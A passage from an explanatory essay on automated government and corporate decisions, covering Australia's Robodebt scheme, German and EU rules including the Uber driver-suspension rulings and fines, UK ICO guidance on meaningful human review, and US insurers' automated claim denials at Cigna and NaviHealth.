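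To dispute a debt, a recipient needed evidence of his pay in each fortnight, perhaps from five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some recipients did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on welfare. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. The debt notices did not explain how the program had calculated the amount.

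Many letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect to raise most debts without hearing from the person. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the first online version of the scheme. The program treated silence as evidence of what a person had earned years earlier, although someone who had moved house might never have received the letter.

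The 10% penalty needed even stronger evidence, because it implied that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income. The Commission found no sign that anyone had considered the grounds for charging it.

### The checks that disappeared

For years before Robodebt, the department had compared its records with the tax office's, but a difference only prompted a review. Officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more precise pay records. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

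The comparison went from advisory to sufficient on its own, although the data proved no more than before. The remaining cases were probably weaker too, since the Commission thought the old reviews had already recovered most of the money owed for those years.

The Commission concluded that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). Losing the old reviews was surely a key factor, but putting a person back would not have been enough. In 2015, before the online system existed, staff ran a manual version of the scheme and also relied on the tax data to raise debts when people did not reply. An officer who averages the cook's earnings by hand also gets A$5,850. The earlier officers had protected people because they could obtain payslips and employers' records, and had to do so before claiming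 a debt.

The department also launched the full online system without properly evaluating the pilots. It had no estimate of how often debts calculated from averaged income were wrong. Checking a few dozen randomly chosen debts against real pay records would probably have exposed the problem.

### Warnings, rulings and repayments

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the Social Security Act. The Act required the department to assess actual fortnightly income. A memo to ministers in February 2015 noted that the plan would need a change in the law. The version that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five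 years, mostly through Robodebt.

By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. The Commission said the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead, Social Services gave the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, a new legal opinion that averaging was permissible "as a last resort". The opinion cited no statute or case. The Australian Government's response to the Commission gives figures of 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the later versions, so about four in five came after the faults were public.

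Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which rejected averaging as proof of a debt in many cases, but the department kept using averaging on everyone else. In 2019 the courts ruled the scheme unlawful, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021). Deanna Amato, a recipient, had brought a test case in the Federal Court, according to Austaxpolicy.

The government settled a class action in November 2020 without admitting liability, although it conceded that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied only on averaging. The court approved the A$112 million settlement in June 2021. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the money covered interest and legal costs.

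The Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. The claimants added a claim of misfeasance in public office, alleging that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia set aside the 2021 orders and approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including up to A$475 million in compensation. Because the parties settled, no court tried the new claim, but the judge thought it was stronger from 2017 onwards.

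People whose debts were based entirely on averaging, and who repaid any of it, can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving a loss. Others can submit evidence for an individual assessment. They include people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had contributed to the death. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, more than a decade after many of the debts. The Commission had already put the scheme's net cost to the government at A$565 million, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

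### Whether the German test would have stopped it

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the facts are known, such as whether to order the removal of an illegal building. A margin of assessment is leeway in applying a vague legal term, with only limited review by the courts.

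Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain in *Germany* (2026), a chapter in a law journal, that the rule is meant to limit full automation to simple decisions and to let legislators, rather than the authority, choose which ones. Authorities have rarely used it, but examples include vehicle registration and notices for the broadcasting fee that German households pay.

Robodebt might have been stopped if Parliament had needed to authorise averaging explicitly. Ministers would then have had to publicly defend a retrospective change to people's entitlements from years earlier, and the Commission had no doubt that such a change would have met opposition. A general permission to use computers would have done much less to stop it. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, has statutory authority to automate decisions, but that authority does not require anyone to examine a particular formula.

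The ban on automating discretion would probably not have stopped Robodebt. Once the cook's fortnightly income is known, the law fixes his benefit and leaves the department no choice. Working out that income is a question of evidence, not discretion, so on paper Robodebt would have looked ideal for full automation. A German court might have used the "last resort" opinion to find that the ban applied, since somebody has to judge whether every better source of evidence has failed, but that is a narrow basis for blocking 433,000 cases.

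German welfare offices follow a separate code. Section 31a of its tenth book allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. This is looser than section 35a because it does not exclude discretionary decisions. It might still have protected the cook better, since an unexplained conflict between two official records seems an excellent reason for an official to look. But *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (Guckelberger 2024) notes that the authority itself decides whether to automate. A department counting on large savings may find few reasons to involve its staff.

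German law's rules on evidence come closer to addressing Robodebt's real fault. Authorities must investigate the facts themselves, and if they automate a decision, they must consider relevant information the person provides that the program would not have found. Robodebt shifted the duty to investigate onto the people it assessed. A duty to consider what they submitted would have helped those who replied, but most people in the pilots never made contact. German tax law adds random checks by officials and a field on the tax return where taxpayers can ask for a person to look at their case.

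According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, most scholars think a decision that breaches section 35a is unlawful but not automatically void, so somebody still has to challenge it.

### Evidence, law and a way to object

A program's output is therefore enough only if the decision involves no discretion and the data are valid evidence for the legal question. The Social Security Act assessed benefits on fortnightly income, and the employer's yearly total could not show what the cook earned in any particular fortnight. The total would have been good evidence against him if the Act had used yearly income.

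Someone also has to check the program's rule against the statute before the program runs, and the people who approve the scheme have to see that person's advice. The Department of Social Services had correct legal advice in 2014. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Cabinet proposals state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on that question.

The person affected must be able to contest the output with evidence they can reasonably be expected to have. They need a notice that reaches them and shows the calculation, and an official who can obtain records from the employer. The Commission wanted the agency to stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows it. It also wanted important tribunal rulings to go to senior officials. Under Robodebt, a recipient could win at the tribunal while the program kept making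 the same mistake with other people.

### Australian law in late 2026

The Commission also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit the systems. The framework would include a clear path to review, plain-language explanations, and published rules that outside experts could examine. The government accepted, at least in principle, every recommendation it responded to. More than three years later, Australia has neither the framework nor the audit body.

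In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework. The Russian news report *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026) notes that ministers had yet to decide which systems it would cover, how people could appeal and who would enforce it. By 5 November the government had still given no date for a draft, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese report from Tin Tức.

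Automation has spread to decisions that call for more judgement than Robodebt did. Since November 2025 a compulsory program has set the level of support for older people receiving care at home. Human assessors collect the information, but they could not override a result they thought was wrong. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports 834 requests for internal review. The government has since allowed corrections only where the result is "clearly incorrect", according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, which quotes the independent MP Kate Chaney.

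A bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, took the opposite approach to section 35a. Its explanatory memorandum described computer systems making "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that automated decisions under the bill would be harder to review. Weisenberger's *Robodebt encore?* (2026) reports that the bill passed in August 2026.

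Chaney introduced a bill with a rival approach on 7 September. It would generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). This ban resembles the German test and would probably have failed to cover Robodebt for the same reason. The bill's other provisions are more relevant. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating, explain each decision to the person affected and let staff override high-risk systems, and the Ombudsman could audit them. The bill was still before the House of Representatives in November.

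Without such a law, people may not know that a program decided their case. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the Information Commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with the legal power to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

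## Uber's driver suspensions: what counts as a human decision in European and UK law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on decisions that a program makes alone. It has applied to companies as well as public bodies since 2018. Some of the most important disputes about it concern Uber, the ride-hailing company. Uber's software flagged drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and they lost access to the app and the income it brought them. Courts and regulators had to work out whether a person had made those decisions.

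### Article 22 and its exceptions

Suppose a driver in Lyon takes a long detour around a closed road, and a program flags the trip as fare inflation and locks her account. Article 22 gives her the right not to be subject to this if there was a decision about her, it was based solely on automated processing, and it had a legal effect on her or a similarly significant one, such as the loss of her income. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person, such as reliability.

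The article is worded as a right, but courts treat it as a ban, so the driver does not have to object first. Metikoš (2023) reads it the same way in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the Uber rulings.

The ban has three exceptions. A company may leave the decision to a program if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. An authorising law must contain its own safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Other articles of the GDPR require the company to tell people that it makes such decisions and to give them meaningful information about their logic and consequences.

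By default, the GDPR prohibits treating a program's output as sufficient for important decisions, but advisory output falls outside Article 22, so companies have a strong reason to say that a person decided. If one click by an employee were enough, the article would be almost useless. EU guidelines therefore count human involvement only if it is meaningful. As Metikoš explains, it must be more than symbolic, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

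### Two reviewers in Kraków

The first big test of that standard involved four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber's software looked for fraud using dozens of rules. Uber said a specialist team in Kraków then investigated each case. Team members had to consider facts beyond the software's findings, and two of them had to agree before an account was permanently deactivated. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this was meaningful human involvement, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

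On paper, this procedure is more demanding than the one-officer review that Canada requires before it refuses a visitor visa. But on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that three of the four decisions were solely automated. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to these drivers. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and temporary block and then made its decision based on the conversation.

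The fourth driver lost on this point. *Uber judgment*, an account of the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber interviewed the driver before the deactivation. The court thought the interview made real human involvement plausible enough.

The first court relied on Uber's description of its procedure, while the second wanted evidence that the procedure had affected the drivers' cases. The second approach is much better, because almost any company can write a protocol that tells staff to use their judgment, whether or not they do.

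It is reasonable to look for an interview, since the Lyon driver could mention the closed road, which the software may have no data on. But an interview is weak proof that anyone weighed her answer, because a company could run a scripted call and close every account afterwards. Records of how often the team cleared flagged drivers would be stronger evidence, though a team that clears nobody may be confirming flags without checking them, or the software may rarely be wrong. To tell the difference, Uber could have put some known false alarms in the queue and counted how many the team caught.

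The appeal court gave two linked judgments on the same day about drivers' requests for information from Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. The drivers wanted to know about programs that matched passengers with drivers, set prices and estimated the probability of fraud. The court granted most of the requests. The companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Trade secrets did not justify withholding everything.

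Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 the District Court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties to two drivers, from the UK and Portugal, plus €4,000 for each further day. Uber still maintained that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

Metikoš welcomes the outcome but objects that the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority had granted an explanation in 2020 for a decision that was not solely automated. Under the Amsterdam reading, a company that can point to a human reviewer escapes both the ban and the duty to explain. Yet the driver may need that explanation to show that the review was a formality. In the deactivation case, the court avoided this problem by expecting Uber to show what its reviewers had done.

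### The fine of €825 million

The regulators' case began separately in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for transferring data outside the EU.

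On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a further fine of €824,990,000, the second largest under the GDPR, for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low, without any human involvement. Uber had also failed to inform drivers properly about these decisions, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

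Uber disputes much of this and has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. In a Reuters report carried by CNA, Uber said it had never automated permanent deactivations. It said the temporary fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not permanently close those accounts without human review. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber also says it ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the deactivations based on ratings in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

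The two sides contradict each other about permanent deactivations. On the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, Uber reportedly answers that they were short, which does not address whether a person made them. A later human review does not help much, because the suspension is itself a decision. If the Lyon driver normally earns €150 a day and gets her account back after three days, she has lost €450 that clearing her name does not return.

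There is still a case for quick suspensions, because a driver who accepts trips with no intention of completing them leaves passengers stranded until someone acts. A platform could let the program suspend an account, have a person review the suspension within the hour, and pay the driver for lost time if the program was wrong. That would be sensible, but the platform would still need one of the three exceptions in Article 22 to cover the suspension until the review.

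The figure of 126 drivers covers only one year of the period and leaves out both the fraud suspensions and the failure to inform drivers. Dividing the fine by that figure gives about €6.5 million per driver, which makes the fine look excessive. The authority has not published its own count of drivers affected, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the fine is proportionate.

The fine also reflects Uber's size more than the number of drivers. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the fine was about 1.85% of turnover, a little under half the maximum, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

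### When the score is already the decision

In the Uber cases, the same company ran the software and closed the accounts. In lending, one company often runs the software and another acts on the result, so each can say that the other made the decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, addressed this problem in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. Someone whom a lender had refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it had used for their score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

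The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would have had no protection in practice. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have done so because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

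Under the judgment, an output can count as the decision even if a loan officer is formally free to depart from it. The court set no percentage for "strongly". Suppose a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its officers may be following the score, or they may have seen payslips and bank statements that would have led them to refuse anyway. A regulator could test this by giving officers the same files with different scores and seeing how often their decisions changed.

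Regulators and courts have since enforced the law on automated credit checks. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled some automated credit scores unlawful in September 2025, and that a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual calculations in November 2025. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

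In February 2025, the Court of Justice considered how much a company must explain about an automated decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check rated her credit as too poor. The court said she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every computing step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

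For the Lyon driver, an explanation of this kind might be that the program counted five trips as suspiciously long and would have left her account open if it had counted only two. She wouldn't need to see the code to check the five trips and point out that four of them passed the closed road.

If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot exempt all trade secrets. This review is a workable answer to the fear that explanations will teach fraudsters to avoid detection, but it is slow for someone who has lost her income.

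### The UK allows automated decisions with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, after it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge.

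| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards |
| Ordinary personal data | Needs a contract that makes it necessary, an authorising law or explicit consent | Needs a lawful basis, but not "recognised legitimate interest" |
| Sensitive personal data | Needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest, on top of an exception | Needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract that makes it necessary or a law that requires or authorises it |
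| Human involvement | Available on request under the contract and consent exceptions | Available on request |

A "recognised legitimate interest" is a purpose that the law approves in advance, so an organisation can use personal data for it without assessing the effect on people's interests. The Act does not allow organisations to rely on such an interest to make a solely automated decision.

Under Article 22C, the organisation must inform people about the decisions it has taken about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If the driver worked in London instead of Lyon, Uber could now generally let a program suspend her, as long as it provided all four safeguards. The drivers in the Amsterdam case would still have had a complaint, because Uber told them that their deactivations were final.

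In effect, the UK has moved the human check from before the decision to after it, and now requires it only if the driver asks. Article 22C sets no deadline for this review, although Article 22D lets ministers add one by regulation.

With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring that a type of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to rule out token reviews or, if they wanted faster automation, to declare that a light check is enough.

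The Act sets different rules for law enforcement and the intelligence services. For police and other law enforcement bodies, the rules cover only decisions with adverse effects. These bodies can also skip the four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then properly reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If an officer could have stepped in but never opened the file, the decision would not count as entirely automated, although it would under the test that applies to everyone else.

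### The regulator's draft tests

The new UK law uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement" without saying what it requires, except that profiling is relevant. The ICO's draft on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), proposes that the reviewer should assess the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should consider the data behind the output. The organisation should record how the reviewer was involved.

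A person's review must come before the decision takes effect to count as involvement in it. If the program locks a driver's account and a person looks at it the next morning, that review is a safeguard, but the suspension is still solely automated. Designing the program does not count as involvement, because the designers know nothing about the driver's case. Entering her data does not count either if the program then makes the decision.

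The draft applies these tests to every decision, so spot checks do not count as human involvement in the decisions left unchecked. If a company reviews 100 of 1,000 automated suspensions, the other 900 still had no human involvement. Random audits can measure the program's error rate, but its output is only advice when a person weighs it before deciding the case.

In an example from the ICO, a manager's warning to a late employee counts as a human decision. The clocking-in system reports that the employee has been late a certain number of times, and the manager reviews the records before choosing to issue the warning. When a bank automatically sets credit limits from customers' profiles, the decision does not count as human, even if a person will look at any case that a customer challenges.

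As the Dutch authority describes it, Uber's ratings system would have failed these tests. They are less good at identifying a poor reviewer. They mostly concern what reviewers know and are allowed to do, so a trained employee with full authority who examines every file but catches only one error in ten could pass. At the costs in the housing-benefit example, that employee's reviews were not worth paying for. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority goes a little further in its March 2025 draft, where it expects reviewers to overrule the program when a case warrants it. But an organisation can only show that its reviewers do this if somebody measures it.

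The draft also narrows what counts as a decision. A program does not make one if it merely applies a rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The ICO might well treat a debt produced by Robodebt's income averaging as a decision, because the program drew a conclusion from personal data about what someone had earned. But an agency could easily persuade itself that the averaging was only a calculation and so was excluded, as it might under Canada's exemption for plain calculations.

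None of this appears to be final yet. The ICO consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026 and, as far as is publicly known, has not issued a finished version since. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the old guidance available until then.

### Employers who thought a person was deciding

The ICO had already examined how organisations apply the idea in recruitment. For *Recruitment rewired*, it gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. *Meaningful human involvement*, a part of that review, reports that most of them thought their tools only supported decisions.

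The tools scored written applications, personality tests, games and video interviews. Employers typically required hiring managers to look at the scores and choose who advanced, so these employers believed that a person was deciding. But the ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of the weaker candidates.

In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every candidate, but reads the green applications first, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button each time.

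This is the reverse of Canada's approve-only visa system, because the program rejects candidates without the careful human reading that successful ones get. Employers' reason is understandable, since a bad hire is expensive and they seldom learn that someone they rejected was a good candidate. When they do reject a good candidate, most of the harm falls on that person.

The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. If a manager spent five minutes on each, reading them all would take about 833 hours, or 22 weeks of full-time work. An employer that buys a tool to avoid that work can't also claim that somebody has weighed every application.

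The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* works through the stages of a typical process:

- The tool rejects everyone below a minimum score. This is a solely automated decision.
- The tool ranks the rest, and managers interview those at the top. A manager rejects the others without considering each application. This is also solely automated.
- A manager chooses between the interviewed candidates after meeting them. This is a human decision.
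- The tool rejects people who answer "no" when asked whether they may legally work in the UK. The ICO does not count this as an automated decision, because the tool only applies a yes-or-no rule that a person set.

The second case is stricter than many employers will expect. Before these tools existed, a busy manager might have rejected half a pile of CVs after a few seconds each, and data protection law would not have regulated the quality of that judgement. The manager in the ICO's example relied on the tool's ranking and so, in the ICO's view, made no judgement, even a poor one, about the people lower down the list.

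The ICO lets employers either involve a person properly in each decision or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the Article 22C safeguards. An employer who wrongly believes that a person is deciding does neither. Many of the employers had not told candidates about automated decisions or set up the required safeguards, although many did have ordinary procedures for challenging a rejection.

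The review is limited evidence. Employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them. It looked at their processes rather than the results for candidates, so it found no actual cases of harm. It also did not report how many of the employers were at fault or how often managers skipped low-scoring applications. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more careful than most, so the problem may well be worse elsewhere.

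The findings also cast doubt on official figures for how common solely automated decisions are. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment of the draft guidance, cites a 2024 survey in which 1% of UK businesses, and 10% of large ones, reported making them. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" and infers that the true figure is low because people remain involved. But the recruitment review found employers using that label for decisions in which nobody was meaningfully involved. The survey relied on businesses' own reports, so it would miss any that wrongly believed their decisions were not solely automated.

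### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would have turned the article from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It also stated that a company could rely on a program alone even if a person could have made the decision.

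National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted. By March 2026 a first compromise text had dropped the change to Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that wants the whole package rejected. A second text, from April, keeps the ban with limited exceptions, according to the Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The April text brings back part of the Commission's idea in a recital, a passage that guides interpretation. Under the recital, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if automation was not the only way to make the decision. The amendment was still pending when the Dutch authority announced Uber's fine in August.

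That recital could matter a great deal to platforms. By Uber's count, 126 European drivers lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, or about one every three days. A small team could have reviewed all of those cases, along with many others that ended in the driver's favour. On a strict reading of "necessary", a platform with so few cases could hardly claim that it needed a program to decide them. Under the April text, a platform's claim would no longer fail just because people could have done the work, though drivers would keep their right to have a person review the decision afterwards.

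## Health insurance: who may deny a claim

American health insurers pay for care only if they consider it medically necessary. Many states have long required a doctor who works for the insurer to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. These rules should limit a program to advising, but two systems cast doubt on whether they do. At Cigna, doctors signed hundreds of thousands of refusals that a program had prepared. At NaviHealth, a program estimated when a patient would be ready to leave a nursing home, and staff reportedly had to make the stay match the estimate.

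### Cigna's batch refusals

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system from internal records and interviews. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for each illness. If a claim is for a procedure not listed for the patient's diagnosis, the program marks it for refusal. A medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, then signs the refusals in batches. Former employees said the directors saw no patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 refusals.

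Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Reading each file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours. One director refused 121,000 claims in the same two months. Cigna sent its directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled.

Former executives said that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process because a nurse and a doctor had to look at the claim. Paying many small claims was therefore cheaper than reviewing them, and the two-threshold rule favored approving them. PxDx made refusal cheap by removing the review. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the PxDx list a nerve test that it had been paying for without question, and it went on to do so. It had expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or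 roughly $135 per refusal, which is less than a proper review of each claim would have cost.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct codes, but the criticism concerns the claims that did not match the list. Cigna also said it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and declined to explain further. An average of 1.2 seconds leaves no time to examine anything. Cigna added that the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody is denied care. That is a fair point, although the patient still gets the bill. The records do not show how many refusals were wrong, and a doctor who had read the files might have refused many of the same claims.

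### An estimate of when a patient will go home

Medicare is federal health insurance for older and some disabled Americans. More than half of the people it covers are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money. After a hospital stay, a patient may need weeks of daily nursing or therapy in a nursing home. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days of this care. Many private plans hire NaviHealth to manage it, and UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought the company in 2020.

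NaviHealth's program, nH Predict, uses details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of six million patients. It produces a six-page report with an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. This description comes from the medical news site STAT, whose 2023 investigation appears on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

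*Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing by UnitedHealth, describes how its staff use the estimate. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, follows the patient's progress and may approve more days but may not refuse them. The coordinator uses the estimate to help choose when to review whether the patient still needs the nursing home. If the coordinator can't approve more days at that review, the case goes to a medical director, who is a physician. UnitedHealth says that only medical directors refuse coverage, that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient, and that they do not rely on nH Predict. NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

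Even on this account, the estimate influences when someone reviews whether payment should stop. If each review had a 10% chance of wrongly ending a patient's coverage, a patient who went through three would have a 27% chance of losing it wrongly. A low estimate that leads to earlier and more frequent reviews can therefore cause wrong refusals even if no doctor has seen it. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement, which would limit this effect if they are free to use it.

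### Targets for matching the estimate

STAT reported that NaviHealth told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days its program projected, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). For an estimate of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the program.

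*Denied by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards entry for STAT's series, describes the 1% figure as an overall target and says that employees who did not stay close to the predictions risked dismissal. An overall target gives a coordinator a little room. If she has 20 patients with estimates of 15 days each, the total is 300 days and her margin is three days. If one patient needs an extra week, the others have to leave a total of four days early.

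Targets like this make staff defer to the program even when they have no automation bias. The coordinator may see that her patient cannot walk and still follow the estimate because she could lose her job if she doesn't. The insurer would have to stop rewarding agreement with the program, or judge her on something else, such as how many patients return to hospital. Training her to be sceptical would not help.

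A target also makes the program harder to evaluate. Many patients leave when payment stops, so if staff end coverage near the predicted date, actual stays will move towards the predictions and the program will look accurate. When STAT investigated, NaviHealth had published no scientific study of how well nH Predict performed.

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth denies the allegations about targets and discipline. Its records may show whether the allegations are true. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors (*Order*, 2026).

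### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

STAT obtained records showing how one estimate passed from person to person. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, entered a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired NaviHealth to manage her care. NaviHealth's program estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days.

NaviHealth repeatedly cited the predictions when assessing whether she still qualified for coverage. Two days before the insurer refused, a NaviHealth medical director cited the predicted 16.6 days and asserted that she had recovered too much to still meet Medicare's criteria. Security Health Plan stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes from that month recorded pain at the top of the scale. She lived alone and could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help.

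More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

The number was a forecast based on other people's recoveries, but a doctor used it as grounds for saying that Walter had recovered. Her nurses' notes could show whether she had, but the forecast could not, much as a yearly income could not show what the cook in the Robodebt example earned in a given fortnight. Walter's file also conflicts with NaviHealth's statement that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations". But hers is a single case from before UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth, and it involved another insurer, so it does not show how UnitedHealth's medical directors work now.

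A 2020 case did involve UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm. Dolores Millam had broken her leg, and her doctor had told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The program predicted a stay of 15 days. A couple of days after the predicted end date, notice came that payment had ended. A judge later ruled that the insurer should pay for her treatment in full. The timing is suspicious, but STAT does not report who relied on the estimate.

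### The lawsuits in late 2026

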